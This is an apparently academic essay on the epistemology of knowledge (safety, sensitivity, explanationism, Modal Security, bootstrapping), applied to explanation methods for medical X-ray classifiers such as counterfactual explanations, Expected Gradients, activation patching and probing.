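In Goldman's barn case, Henry sees a real barn clearly, and his belief seems unsafe only because there are fake barns nearby. Sosa's version of safety has difficulty explaining why the belief is unsafe if it is "*that* is a barn", about the particular building in front of him. If that building could not have been anything but a barn, the belief could not have been false. To count it as unsafe, we have to include the false belief he would have formed about a different building.

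Vandenburgh suggests counting a possibility as close enough to matter if its probability, given the person's evidence or a system's output, exceeds some threshold. Suppose that the threshold is 5% and that Henry's road has one real barn and nineteen fakes, each equally likely to be the one he sees. Given that he sees something that looks like a barn, the probability that it is a fake is 95%, so that possibility is close. On a road with one fake for every 999 real barns, the probability is 0.1%, so the possibility is distant. Similarly, if a computer system for detecting Covid also reports Covid whenever a patient has SARS, even its correct reports are unsafe in a hospital with many SARS patients, though they may be safe elsewhere.

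The answer depends on which area we choose. Fakes are common on Henry's road but very rare in the country as a whole. Vandenburgh prefers the local frequency, because it is what Henry would find if he sampled barns from his surroundings. But this does not specify how far those surroundings extend, and people's judgements change if, for example, Henry could not have walked to any of the fakes. Philosophers also agree less about the original case than textbooks suggest. Grundmann cites a 2016 experiment by Horvath and Wiegmann in which most of the expert epistemologists did not share the textbook view that Henry lacks knowledge.

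A probability threshold alone gives the wrong result for the lottery. A one-in-a-million chance of winning is below any threshold we would want to use, so the belief that the ticket lost would count as safe. Vandenburgh's *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge* avoids this by applying the threshold only to errors in the causal connection between a fact and the evidence for it.

Suppose you see what looks like a sheep in a field and believe that a sheep is there. Two kinds of error are possible. Something else might look like a sheep, or something might hide a sheep that is there. Vandenburgh counts an alternative as relevant if every error in it either has actually happened or has a probability, given your evidence, above the threshold. Your belief is *causally safe* if it is true in every relevant alternative in which you have the same evidence. Normally, you are looking at a real sheep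 and lookalikes are rare enough to ignore, so your belief is causally safe.

Suppose you are looking at a sheep-shaped rock while a real sheep stands out of sight elsewhere in the field. A lookalike has actually fooled you, so the alternative with a rock and no sheep is relevant, and your belief is not causally safe. Ordinary safety does not always rule out such a belief. If the land around the field is so barren that the sheep could not easily have been anywhere else, your belief that there is a sheep in the field is true in every close world. Dutant (2010) makes the same criticism in *Two Notions Of Safety*. In a similar example from Hiller and Neta, a broken thermometer happens to show the right temperature for a substance that would have exploded at any other temperature. Someone who reads it could not easily have been wrong, but still does not know the temperature. So a justified true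 belief can be safe without being knowledge.

In the lottery, your evidence is the odds, which the draw did not cause and which would have been the same whichever ticket had won. The possibility that your ticket won therefore involves no error in a causal connection, so it remains relevant however improbable it is. This account is a clear improvement, but it requires deciding which causal model to use and what counts as an error in it.

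### The Halloween party and the atomic clock

Some philosophers argue that safety is not necessary for knowledge. In a case from Juan Comesaña, Andy is giving a Halloween party at a house that is hard to find, so he has hired Judy to stand at a crossroads and send guests down the left-hand road. He doesn't want Michael to come, so if Judy sees Michael, she is to give him the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to another house. One guest seriously considers dressing up as Michael but decides against it at the last moment. Judy sends him left, and the party is there. Comesaña thinks the guest knows where the party is, although he could easily have worn the costume, received the same directions and been wrong.

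The chapter *Safety* in the book *Basic Knowledge and Conditions on Knowledge* replies that once the guest has decided not to wear the disguise, the worlds in which he wears it are no longer close. If he had decided by tossing a coin, those worlds would still be close, but it would also be less clear that he knew where the party was. The chapter supports this with a version in which Judy tosses a coin to decide whether to have the party moved. The guest doesn't seem to know where the party is in that version, even if it isn't moved.

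This reply won't work for Tomas Bogardus's atomic clock case. Smith reads the right time from an accurate clock that is running normally. A radioactive isotope nearby could decay at any moment and disrupt the clock, but it doesn't. The danger is still present when Smith forms his belief, yet he seems to know the time.

Grundmann does not think it matters whether the danger has passed. In his view, we should hold fixed only the method, and not an earlier decision just because it has already happened. The method can include external conditions, such as those in which someone observes something. He also rejects the suggestion that the disguise world is distant because so much is different there. Judy's phone call and the change of house would both have followed from the disguise, just as a nuclear war might have followed if Nixon had pressed a button.

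If Smith's method is to read a properly working clock, the worlds in which the isotope has disrupted the clock don't count, and his belief is safe. But we need a reason to allow this description that doesn't also let a defender say that Henry's method is to look at real barns. Grundmann says that any choice of what to hold fixed must be well motivated, and he mentions normal external stimuli, the function of the method and the intentions of the person using it. For example, he says that someone who looks at a clock during the only minute of the day when it works does not learn the time, because people intend to rely on clocks that work all day. His approach is plausible for clocks, but it makes a belief's safety depend heavily on how we describe the method.

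For Vandenburgh, the party guest and Smith know because no error actually happened and errors of these kinds are rare. People seldom move a party after inviting guests, and isotopes seldom disrupt clocks. But suppose an enemy tampers with one clock 99 days in 100 and happens to leave it alone today. Vandenburgh says someone who reads it can still know the time, because most other clocks in the area are fine. This is harder to accept, because if fake barns along one road can prevent Henry from knowing, it is not obvious why a clock's own history should matter less than the condition of the clocks around it.

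### Being safe from error

Christian Piller (2019) thinks the whole debate has been about the wrong kind of safety. In *Beware of Safety*, he compares wanting true beliefs to wanting comfortable shoes. When we buy shoes, we look for a pair that fits the feet we already have. Similarly, when we want to find out the truth, we want our beliefs to fit the world, whatever it is like, rather than wanting the world to fit the beliefs we already have.

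In Piller's example, a man wakes up on the day of his nine o'clock wedding and sees from his watch that it is ten to nine. He badly wants to know the time, so he shouts to someone in the street, who confirms it. But he doesn't want it to *be* ten to nine, in the actual world or in close ones. Piller concludes that wanting to know the time does not involve wanting this belief to be safe. We assess safety by starting from a particular belief and asking whether the world would match it, and sensitivity by starting from the world and asking what the person would believe.

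An obvious objection is that the man doesn't want his belief to be true either, and nobody concludes that truth is irrelevant to knowledge. Piller correctly replies that wanting to know what time it is differs from wanting "it is ten to nine" to be something one knows. But a defender of safety can draw the same distinction and say that the man wants *whatever* belief he ends up with to be one that could not easily have been false. Sosa described the desire in roughly these terms in 2001. So the argument does not show that safety has no place in epistemology.

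Piller has a better argument that safe beliefs are not enough to make a *person* safe from error. His example is a brother who notices insults only when people shout obscenities in his face. If ten people insult him and only two shout, he believes that those two have insulted him. Both beliefs are safe, because he would not have formed them without an unmistakable insult. But he wrongly thinks that the other eight were polite. Checking whether his beliefs that someone has insulted him could easily have been false would not reveal these errors, because it leaves out the insults he misses.

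Piller proposes that people are safe from error to the extent that they are sensitive to the relevant distinctions, such as that between insults and other remarks. His notion of sensitivity differs somewhat from Nozick's. Someone can be sensitive in Piller's sense if they get the answer right across the close worlds, whichever way the facts turn out, so they need not be able to detect a distant possibility, such as being a brain in a vat. He prefers a version based on abilities, which requires only that a person can tell the difference under normal conditions. Someone can have the ability to recognise red things even if they would fail in the dark. By this standard, Henry can tell barns from other buildings even on a road full of fakes, though Piller leaves open how much sensitivity knowledge requires. In his view, how much sensitivity a person *needs* depends on how bad mistakes would be,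 just as builders wear helmets but not full body armour.

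## How learning why a belief is held can support or undermine it

Whether a belief is sensitive or safe depends on what the person would have believed in other possible worlds. We cannot observe those worlds, so any evidence has to come from the actual one. An explanation of why the person holds the belief can provide such evidence. It can also count against the belief, as when a juror realises that she believed a witness only because of his accent.

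### Weighing an explanation

An explanation supports the claim that a belief is sensitive if we would be more likely to find that explanation when the belief is sensitive than when it isn't. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, tells us by how much:

odds after = odds before × P(explanation | sensitive) / P(explanation | not sensitive)

The same formula works for safety. The explanation makes no difference if the ratio is 1 and counts against the belief if the ratio is below 1.

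Suppose a hospital uses one of the two X-ray rules, but a doctor doesn't know which. Rule A relies on clouded lungs, and rule B relies on the ward's marker. Learning that the hospital's rule was right on 980 of 1,000 films doesn't help the doctor tell which rule it is, because both rules have that record. The doctor then runs a program that highlights the parts of a film that mattered most to the output. Such programs make mistakes, so suppose it highlights the lungs with probability 0.9 if the hospital uses rule A and 0.3 if it uses rule B. Suppose also that the doctor starts with a probability of 0.5 for each rule. If the program highlights the lungs, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3, or 3, and the probability of rule A rises to 0.75. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.1/0.7, and the probability of rule A falls to 0.125.

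A doctor who initially gave rule A a probability of 0.1 would raise it only to 0.25 after seeing the highlighted lungs. The picture would provide no evidence for rule A if the program highlighted the lungs on every chest X-ray. It also matters how the picture was chosen. Suppose the company selling the system makes three independent pictures and shows the doctor one with highlighted lungs if it can. The probability that at least one picture has highlighted lungs is 0.999 under rule A and 0.657 under rule B, so seeing such a picture would raise an initial probability of 0.5 for rule A only to about 0.60.

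Even when rule A correctly reports disease, its report is sensitive only if nothing else was clouding the lungs. If nothing else was clouding them in nine out of ten such cases, and rule B's reports are never sensitive, then a 0.75 probability that rule A produced the report gives a probability of about 0.68 that the report is sensitive.

An explanation can also show that a report is insensitive without making it less likely to be true. Suppose the doctor learns for certain that the hospital uses rule B, and knows that 490 of the 500 films with the marker came from sick patients. The doctor should still be 98% confident that a patient whose film has the marker is ill, but no longer has any reason to think that the report depended on that patient's lungs. The doctor is then in much the same position as someone who believes from the odds that their lottery ticket lost.

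If the doctor then learns that the outbreak ended before this patient arrived, the marker is no longer a reason to think the patient is ill, but the new information isn't evidence that the patient is healthy. Philosophers call evidence that removes support in this way *undermining*, and evidence that a belief is false, such as a negative blood test, *rebutting*.

### Modal Security

In *Modal Security*, Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019) argue for a principle of the same name, on which evidence undermines a belief only if it gives reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or reason to doubt that it is safe. They reason that if undermining evidence does not suggest that a belief is false, it must suggest that the belief lacks some other important feature, and sensitivity and safety are leading candidates.

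Familiar examples fit the principle. If you learn that a pill gave you an opinion and could just as easily have given you the opposite one, you have reason to think your belief is unsafe. If you learn that you would have thought yourself a good driver however badly you drove, you have reason to think your belief is insensitive.

The converse is false, as another of their examples shows. Suppose a mad scientist rolled a die and would have put your brain in a vat unless it landed on six, which it did. You could easily have been wrong in thinking you have hands, but learning about the die gives you no reason to stop thinking so.

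Clarke-Doane and Baras are mainly interested in *debunking arguments*, which try to discredit a whole class of beliefs by explaining where they came from. Richard Joyce and Sharon Street have defended an evolutionary version, which says that people believe they ought to feed their children because ancestors who believed it left more descendants. This explanation would work just as well if there were no moral facts. Debunkers conclude that learning it should make us give up our moral beliefs, at least if we think they are about facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks.

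Clarke-Doane and Baras reply that the explanation gives us no reason to doubt that our moral beliefs are sensitive and safe. For example, we believe that killing people for fun is wrong. We could easily have been mistaken about this only if the claim could easily have been false or we could easily have believed the opposite. Most moral realists think that basic moral truths are necessary, so if this claim is true, it could not have been false. And if evolution was bound to give us the belief, as debunkers often suggest, we could not easily have believed the opposite.

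The belief is also trivially sensitive on Lewis's account, because it could not have been false. Extending the test to impossible worlds would make it too strict. We would presumably still think killing people for fun was wrong in an impossible world where it is fine, so our belief would fail the test. But our belief in chairs would fail too, because we would still think that atoms arranged in the shape of a chair made up a chair even if they did not.

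Some moral truths are contingent. Hitler, for example, was wicked but might not have been. If he hadn't been, he would have acted differently, and we would not have believed that he was wicked. So this belief seems to be non-trivially sensitive.

The same reply applies to Paul Benacerraf and Hartry Field's challenge to mathematics. Numbers, if they exist, don't seem to cause anything, so it is hard to see how mathematicians' beliefs came to match the facts about numbers. Field argued that we should lose confidence in a theory if our beliefs about its subject could be right only by a huge coincidence. But if mathematical truths are necessary, and mathematicians could not easily have reached different conclusions, their beliefs are safe.

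Joyce thinks arithmetic is in a better position than morality, because we can't explain how believing that 1 + 1 = 2 helped our ancestors without assuming that it is true. For example, someone is likely to be eaten if they see one lion to the left and one to the right and conclude there are no lions. Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, answers that this explanation needs only a truth of logic. If exactly one lion is on the left, exactly one is on the right, and no lion is in both places, then there are exactly two lions. This claim is about lions and does not require numbers to exist.

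Clarke-Doane also denies that a belief is reliable just because its explanation implies that it is true. Every explanation implies every logical truth. If someone believes a logical truth because an authority chose it by tossing a coin, the explanation of their belief implies that it is true, but they could easily have believed the opposite. So an explanation that supports safety has to include information about how the belief could have varied.

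The most difficult cases for Modal Security are those in which neither the truth nor the belief could easily have been different. Suppose Jan uses a computer to find out which numbers are prime, then learns that it was stuck on the answer "prime" for the last ten numbers, all of which happened to be prime. This undermines Jan's beliefs, even though those ten numbers could not have failed to be prime and the stuck computer would not have given a different answer. Clarke-Doane and Baras reply that Jan could easily have typed in a number that wasn't prime and believed that it was. Safety also covers similar propositions, so Jan has reason to think that the beliefs are unsafe.

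David Faraci tries to rebut this answer with the example of a random number generator that produces only primes in every possible world. But it is hard to see how the generator is random if it could not have produced a non-prime. Even some critics of Modal Security think the example is incoherent.

### Objections from testimony and achievement

Korman and Locke (2023), in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, argue that principles of this kind are either too weak to block debunking arguments or too strong to be true.

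A weak version requires only that undermining evidence leave the person unjustified in thinking that their belief is sensitive and safe. Korman and Locke accept this version but think debunkers can too. To conclude that our belief that promises create obligations is safe, we have to assume that promises create obligations in every close world, which is itself a moral belief. So if the evolutionary explanation undermines our moral beliefs, it also undermines our reason for thinking they are safe.

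A strong version requires undermining evidence to be positive evidence that the belief is insensitive or unsafe. Evolution doesn't seem to provide such evidence, so this version would block the debunker's argument. But evidence can undermine a belief without meeting this requirement. Suppose Abe tells Wanda that worms are insects, and she believes him because Ben vouches for him. Then Cas, whom she has good reason to trust, tells her that Ben is unreliable. Wanda should no longer believe that worms are insects, although she has no evidence that Abe is unreliable. Similarly, learning that the highlighting program was broken would not give the doctor evidence for rule B, but it would lower the probability of rule A from 0.75 back to 0.5.

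Clarke-Doane and Baras had already considered a case like Wanda's and revised their principle to allow for it. Under the revised principle, evidence can also undermine a belief by undermining the person's belief that it is sensitive and safe. Korman and Locke reply that this principle no longer blocks the debunker's argument, because the evolutionary explanation could undermine our moral beliefs in the same way.

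I think this reply succeeds against the revised principle.

But it shows only that the principle can't rule out the debunker's conclusion. The debunker still has to explain why learning about evolution should undermine moral beliefs.

In *Debunking, Epistemic Achievement, and Undermining Defeat*, Klenk (2022) treats knowledge as an achievement, so a person knows something only if they are right largely because of their own cognitive abilities. Klenk imagines a princess who believes everything in a certain book because she loves its green cover. Her father has his mathematicians write only mathematical truths in whichever book she will like. Her beliefs are safe and sensitive, but she deserves no credit for being right and doesn't seem to know any of the mathematics. Klenk concludes that learning we would deserve no credit for being right can undermine a belief without casting doubt on its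 safety or sensitivity, and that evolution might undermine our moral beliefs in this way.

The example is better evidence about knowledge than about undermining. If the princess learned the whole story, she would have excellent reason to trust the book. If she learned only that she believed the book because of its colour, she would have reason to give up her beliefs, but also reason to think them unsafe.

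### Believing something because it is true

Korman and Locke think that debunking explanations work by showing that the facts played no part in producing the belief. Bogardus and Perrin (2020), in *Knowledge is Believing Something Because It's True*, turn this idea into a theory of knowledge called *explanationism*, on which a person knows something if and only if they believe it because it is true. When you see a computer on your desk, you believe it is there because it looks that way, and it looks that way because it is there.

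A test adapted from Michael Strevens's work on science can be used to decide whether the truth of a belief matters enough to its explanation. We start with everything that helps explain why the person holds the belief, then remove as much detail as we can without making the explanation fail. Whatever is left made a difference to the belief. Rule A's correct report of disease passes this test because the disease clouded the lungs and the clouding led to the report. Rule B's report fails because the marker would have produced it with or without the disease.

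Bogardus and Perrin (2023), in *A Defense of Explanationism against Recent Objections*, apply the test to an example from Gualtiero Piccinini. Someone who knows that the rat is on the vat says so. A second person hears "the cat is on the mat" and passes that on, and a third mishears it as "the rat is on the vat" and believes it. The truth started this chain, but if the mishearing was random, a different message could just as easily have led to the same belief, so the third person doesn't believe it *because* it is true.

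Bogardus and Perrin's main argument against sensitivity and safety uses the example of an atomic clock. Smith looks at the clock at 8:22 and it correctly reads 8:22, but if an isotope had decayed, it would have frozen the clock at that reading. Smith could therefore easily have looked a minute earlier or later and seen the same reading. Bogardus and Perrin conclude that his belief is neither safe nor sensitive, but that he knows the time, since the clock reads 8:22 because it is 8:22.

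Bogardus and Perrin also use the clock against Modal Security. Suppose Smith knows about the isotope and already thinks that his belief is unsafe. Learning that the clock has actually frozen would still undermine his belief. They add a second isotope that could restart the clock, so that it works in the same proportion of close worlds as before and the news gives Smith no further reason to doubt that his belief is safe. But their argument requires Smith to have known the time even after learning that an isotope next to the clock was overdue to decay. This is doubtful, since a sensible person who learned that would look for another clock.

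Mortini, in *The Explanationist and the Modalist*, argues that believing something because it is true isn't enough for knowledge. He describes a clock with a manufacturing defect that makes it stop at exactly 8:22, just as Russell happens to look at it. The clock reads 8:22 because it is 8:22, so Russell believes the truth because it is true. But Mortini thinks nobody can learn the time from a stopped clock. Bogardus and Perrin reply that the clock is only just *stopping*, so this is the last moment Russell could learn the time from it. Their reply is consistent, but it makes Russell's knowledge depend on a fraction of a second that he could not have noticed.

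Fake barns cause a different problem for explanationism. Bogardus and Perrin suggest that Henry may believe there is a barn because he is surrounded by things that look like barns, rather than because he is looking at a real one. They compare this to a car that gets a puncture after a truck spills nails across the road. We can explain the puncture without mentioning the particular nail. Mortini objects that this might explain why Henry doesn't know that there is *a* barn on the hill, but Henry still seems to believe that *that building* is a barn because it is one. Explanationism would then imply that he knows that the building on the hill is a barn without knowing that there is a barn on the hill.

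Mortini prefers a version of safety that holds the environment fixed as well as the method. This makes Smith's belief safe and Henry's unsafe, as Mortini wants. But like Grundmann's reply to the clock case, it needs a principled way to decide what to hold fixed.

Explanationism also has trouble with things we have not observed. *Consequences of Explanationism* (2025) presents two cases of knowledge by deduction as counterexamples to the claim that knowledge requires believing something because it is true. Ernie's rubbish bag raises a related difficulty. His dropping the bag down the chute, not its arrival, explains his belief that it is in the basement. For beliefs about the future, Bogardus and Perrin endorse Alan Goldman's suggestion that the same facts can explain both the belief and the event. If we extend this to Ernie, he can know where the bag is, because his dropping it explains both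 his belief and the bag's being in the basement. But a patient's stay on the ward also helps explain both the marker on the film and the infection. An explanationist who accepts Ernie's belief as knowledge therefore needs another reason to reject rule B's report.

Bhogal, in *Explanationism vs Modalism in Debunking (and Theory Choice)*, tries to settle the dispute by asking how we choose between theories. If a friend says she tossed a coin fifty times and it always landed heads, we should doubt either that the coin was fair or that she is telling the truth, because otherwise the result would be a huge coincidence. Bhogal argues that we should likewise doubt a theory on which our moral beliefs match independent moral facts for no reason. This argument does not require us to decide when a particular moral belief is justified, but it also does not tell us whether a particular belief is sensitive.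 For example, Rule B's record is no coincidence, because the outbreak explains it, but the rule's reports are still insensitive.

These theories require different things from an explanation of an X-ray report. Sensitivity and safety theories require it to show what the system would have reported in other cases, such as if the patient's lungs had been clear. Explanationism requires it to trace the actual report back to the disease. Someone could trace one report this way without learning how the system handles similar films, or could learn that by testing the system without tracing any report. If Klenk is right, the explanation also has to show that the success was due to the believer's abilities, and a correct account of the system might not show this about the doctor who relies on it.

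### Knowing that one is not mistaken

An explanation may convince you that your belief is sensitive, but knowledge may not require sensitivity. Jonathan Vogel argues that if it did, you could never know that you are not mistaken. In his example, you know that your friend Omar has new shoes, and you also believe that you are not wrong about this. If you were wrong, you would falsely believe that Omar had new shoes, and you would still believe that you were not wrong. So your second belief is insensitive, even though it seems easy to know that you are not wrong.

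Kelly Becker and Joe Salerno reply that you can sensitively believe the slightly different claim that Omar has new shoes and you believe he does. If he had not bought any, you would not have believed that he had. But you could then know that you have a true belief about Omar's shoes without knowing that you don't have a false one, which is an odd result.

Wallbridge (2016), in *Sensitivity and Higher-Order Knowledge*, argues that Vogel ignores the basis of the belief. If Omar is honest, he would not easily have misled you, so if you had been wrong about his shoes, you would probably have been relying on something else. Any belief that you were right would then have had a different basis from your actual one. This reply works on the closest-world version of sensitivity but not on the same-method version, because if you had relied on Omar and he had misled you, you would still have believed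 that you were right. Wallbridge thinks that once Vogel's objection takes account of the basis, it is just the familiar objection that sensitivity conflicts with closure.

The same difficulty affects beliefs about sensitivity. Korman and Locke consider your belief that you have hands and your further belief that this first belief is sensitive. In the closest world where the first belief isn't sensitive, your senses would still seem to be working, so you would still think it was sensitive. Your further belief is therefore insensitive, but they point out that learning this gives you no reason to doubt that you have hands. This suggests that we can reasonably rely on a belief even when our further belief that it is sensitive is insensitive.

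Safety avoids Vogel's problem. If you could not easily have been wrong about Omar's shoes, you could not easily have been wrong in thinking that you were not mistaken about them. But safety has more trouble with another of Vogel's examples. *Tell Me You Love Me*, by Titelbaum, describes Roxanne, who has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable, though in fact it is. Each day she reads the gauge, forms a belief about how much fuel is in the tank, and notes that the gauge was right. After ten days she concludes that its record is perfect, so it must be reliable. This reasoning is called *bootstrapping*, and it is clearly a bad way to find out whether a gauge works.

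Sensitivity explains why, since Roxanne would still have concluded that the gauge was reliable if it had been stuck. But if the gauge is reliable in every close world, her conclusion could not easily have been false, so it seems safe. A defender of safety could reply that she might easily have used the same method on a faulty gauge in another car. Whether that counts as the same method again depends on how broadly we describe it.

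Bayes' theorem gives a simpler diagnosis. Roxanne would have found ten matches whether or not the gauge worked, because she was comparing its readings with beliefs she had taken from those readings. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and her record is no evidence that the gauge works. Similarly, a computer system's account of its own workings is no evidence of how it works if it would have given the same account however it worked.

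Now suppose a mechanic opens the tank and finds a float that rises and falls with the fuel and moves the needle. The mechanic would have been much less likely to find this if the gauge had been broken, so this explanation does support the claim that the gauge works. Roxanne can accept it without bootstrapping, because the evidence for it doesn't come from the gauge.

The mechanic's explanation can also make her belief that the gauge works sensitive. Suppose 97 of every 100 broken gauges have a fault that the mechanic would notice and tell her about. Then if the gauge were broken, the probability that she would not believe it worked would be 0.97, which is above Roush's sensitivity threshold of 0.95. On Nozick's version, sensitivity depends on whether the gauge, if broken, would have had a fault that the mechanic would miss.

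But this does not make Roxanne's belief that *she is not mistaken about the fuel* sensitive. If she relies on the mechanic and is still wrong, something must have fooled them both, and she would still think she was right. More inspections would make such an error less likely, but they would not change what she would believe if it happened. The mechanic, however, can sensitively believe that Roxanne is not mistaken. If she had been wrong because of a broken float, the mechanic would have seen it. Vogel's problem is therefore partly about judging one's own beliefs, and someone else with independent evidence need not face it.

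The mechanic still relies on eyesight, and could not show that eyesight is reliable just by looking at more floats. If we had to verify every source before trusting it, we could never begin. But if we may trust a source without verifying it, we need to explain why Roxanne can't use her gauge to show that the gauge is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* concludes that no solution to this problem is completely satisfactory.

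## Using explanations to show that an output tracked the relevant evidence

An X-ray system can respond to a disease only through what appears on the film, such as clouding in the lungs. The claim that its report of disease is sensitive therefore has two parts. If the patient had been healthy, the lungs would have been clear, and if the lungs had been clear, the system would not have reported disease. The first part depends on the connection between the disease and the clouding, which we can call the *subject link* because it belongs to the subject matter, here medicine. The second depends on the connection between the clouding and the report, which we can call the *system link*.

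An explanation of how the system works is evidence only about the system link. Someone could know everything about rule A, which reports disease when the lungs look clouded, without knowing how often healthy people have clouded lungs.

Suppose that 95% of healthy patients have clear lungs, and that the system gives a negative report for 98% of the healthy patients with clear lungs. Then at least 0.95 × 0.98, or 93.1%, of healthy patients get a negative report. The true figure could be as high as 98.1%, because the system might also give a negative report to the 5% whose lungs are clouded for a reason other than the disease. Roush's threshold for sensitivity was 95%, so the system may or may not meet it. Making the system follow the clouding more closely would not necessarily help, because a system that reported disease exactly when the lungs were clouded would be wrong about all of that 5%.

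The 98% has to be measured on patients who are healthy *and* have clear lungs, because counterfactuals aren't always transitive. Suppose that a sick patient's lungs would have been clear if the patient had been healthy, and that the system would not have reported disease if the lungs had been clear. It doesn't follow that the system would not have reported disease if the patient had been healthy. The closest world with clear lungs may be one in which the patient is in the same bed at an earlier stage of the illness. But if the patient had been healthy, they might have had a routine film at a clinic whose labels the system mistakes for a sign of disease. This matters in practice because researchers usually test the link between clear lungs and the system's report by altering the film of a patient who really is sick.

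The philosopher Emily Sullivan calls doubt about how a model connects to the world *link uncertainty*. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan 2019) argues that missing evidence for this connection limits what scientists can understand from a model more than the model's complexity or opacity does. In later work, Sullivan adds that a model's inner details matter less than the higher-level features it relies on. In the X-ray example, a doctor who knows that rule B relies on the ward's marker doesn't need to see its code, but does need to know about the outbreak on the ward. Sullivan also compares these models to toy models, which show only how something could happen until evidence ties them to the world. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen 2026) instead treats them as phenomenological models, which describe a pattern without giving its causes. On either view, looking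 inside a model is not enough to establish the subject link.

### Changing the input until the output changes

The best-known kind of *counterfactual explanation* comes directly from the sensitivity condition. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) replaces the first p in that condition with q, which gives "if q were false, S would not believe p", where S is the believer and q is something the belief depends on. For example, S might believe that someone is trustworthy (p) because they are a Capricorn (q). If S would not have believed this of a Gemini, then q explains the belief, even though star signs have nothing to do with trustworthiness. Wachter and colleagues point out that such a statement describes only what S believes, and that we can make it without knowing of any causal connection between q and p.

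For a computer system, the explanation states which input values led to the output and which other values would have led to a different one. A bank might tell an applicant that it refused their loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have approved it if their income had been £45,000. Wachter and colleagues wanted people to be able to understand an automated decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, without needing to understand how the system works.

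To find such an explanation, we keep the system fixed and search for an altered input x′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The original input is x, the system's output for the altered input is f(x′), and the output we want is y′. The first term penalises altered inputs that don't give the desired output, and the second penalises those that are far from the original. We repeat the search with larger and larger values of λ until the output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance as follows:

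d(x, x′) = sum over all features k of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which measures how much the feature typically varies in the data. A change in income therefore counts as small if people's incomes often differ by that much. This measure also favours changing a few features over changing many, which makes the explanations easier to read.

The choice of distance measure can greatly affect which change counts as closest. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, then looked for the closest change to each student's data that would make the network predict an average result. One student, recorded as black, had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. With ordinary squared distance, the closest change switched the student's race to white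 and raised the grade average to an unrealistic 5.3. When they rescaled each feature by how much it varied, the closest change still switched the race to white, but raised the grade average only to 3.4 and the exam score to 33.4.

For the students recorded as white, the explanations left race unchanged, although the same network was clearly using it. So if an explanation of this kind changes a feature, the output depended on that feature, but the output may also have depended on features the explanation left unchanged.

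When we replace p with q, a counterfactual explanation can be good even though the report it explains is insensitive. An example is "If the film had not carried the marker, rule B would not have reported disease." The explanation gives us the system link for whatever feature the search happened to change, but we still have to ask whether that feature would have been different if the patient had been healthy.

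Changing an input also differs from changing a fact. A healthy patient's film might differ from a sick patient's in many ways at once, while the search is designed to change as little as possible. The search may also find an image that no patient could have produced. Wachter and colleagues note that the search is essentially the method researchers use to make *adversarial* images, which fool a classifier with changes too small for people to notice. They conclude that an altered input should be close to the original and also come from a possible world, and that achieving this for images needed further research.

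To test sensitivity, we work out what the film would have looked like if the patient had been healthy and see what the system outputs for that film. This reverses the method of choosing an output and looking for an input that produces it.

### Scoring the parts of the input

A *feature attribution* scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. For images, researchers often display the scores as a *saliency map*, like the picture of highlighted lungs that the doctor used in the earlier example.

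The simplest score is the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. But a system that is already very confident may hardly react to small changes, even in pixels it relies on. A method called *Expected Gradients* therefore compares the film with a set of reference films:

score of pixel i = average of (x_i − x′_i) × (gradient for pixel i at the image x′ + α(x − x′))

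Here x is the film we want to explain, x′ is a randomly chosen reference film, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The method blends the two films in a proportion set by α and measures how strongly the output responds to pixel i in the blend. It multiplies this by the difference between the two films at that pixel, then averages the result over many reference films and blends. The pixel scores add up to the difference between the system's output for this film and its average output for the reference films.

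Even an accurate attribution can fail to show whether the output would have changed if the evidence had been different. Let c be 1 if the lungs are clouded and 0 if they are clear, and let m be 1 if the film carries the marker and 0 if it doesn't. A "both" system outputs c × m, so it reports disease only when both signs are present. An "either" system outputs c + m − c × m, so it reports disease when at least one is present. If a film has both signs and the reference film has neither, Expected Gradients gives the clouding and the marker a score of 0.5 each for both systems. But if the lungs had been clear, the "both" system would have output 0, while the "either" system would still have output 1.

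A high score for the lungs is evidence that the clouding contributed to the report. To find out whether the report would have been different without the clouding, someone has to remove it from the image and run the system again.

### Changing the system's internal states

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones. With access to these numbers, researchers can change them directly. In *activation patching*, a researcher first runs the network on a film with clouded lungs and on a matching film with clear lungs, and saves some of the numbers that one layer produced for the clear film. The researcher then runs the clouded film again, swaps in the saved numbers at that layer, and lets the rest of the calculation continue. The effect of the swap is:

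effect = (clouded output − output after the swap) / (clouded output − clear output)

Suppose the network gives disease a probability of 0.9 for the clouded film and 0.1 for the clear one, and the swap lowers the 0.9 to 0.3. The swap removes 0.6 of the 0.8 difference between the films, an effect of 0.75, so the swapped numbers carry much of the influence of the clouding. If swapping the same numbers has no effect when the two films differ only in their markers, that is some evidence that those numbers respond to the lungs in particular. But the marker could still affect the report through other numbers. A swap can also put the network in a state that no real film would produce, the same problem that adversarial images raise.

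*Probing* provides weaker evidence. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from the numbers in one layer of a network. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) uses probes to study a model trained on X-rays and their written reports. The suspected shortcut is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, so an X-ray that shows one often comes from a patient who already has a diagnosis. The probes revealed shortcut learning at different layers. However, a probe can succeed just because a layer contains information about the drain, even if the network doesn't use it to reach its answer. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to change the numbers or the X-ray and see whether the answer changes.

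### Detecting Covid from X-rays

The study behind Vandenburgh's Covid example used several of these methods together. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way as several published Covid detectors. Their first collection combined 408 films of Covid patients from scientific papers and websites with 112,120 Covid-negative films from one American hospital. A network could get every answer right just by recognising the source. Janizek called this arrangement "worst-case confounding" (quoted in University of Washington's Allen School, 2021). The second collection seemed less likely to allow this, because its 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative films all came from the same region of Spain.

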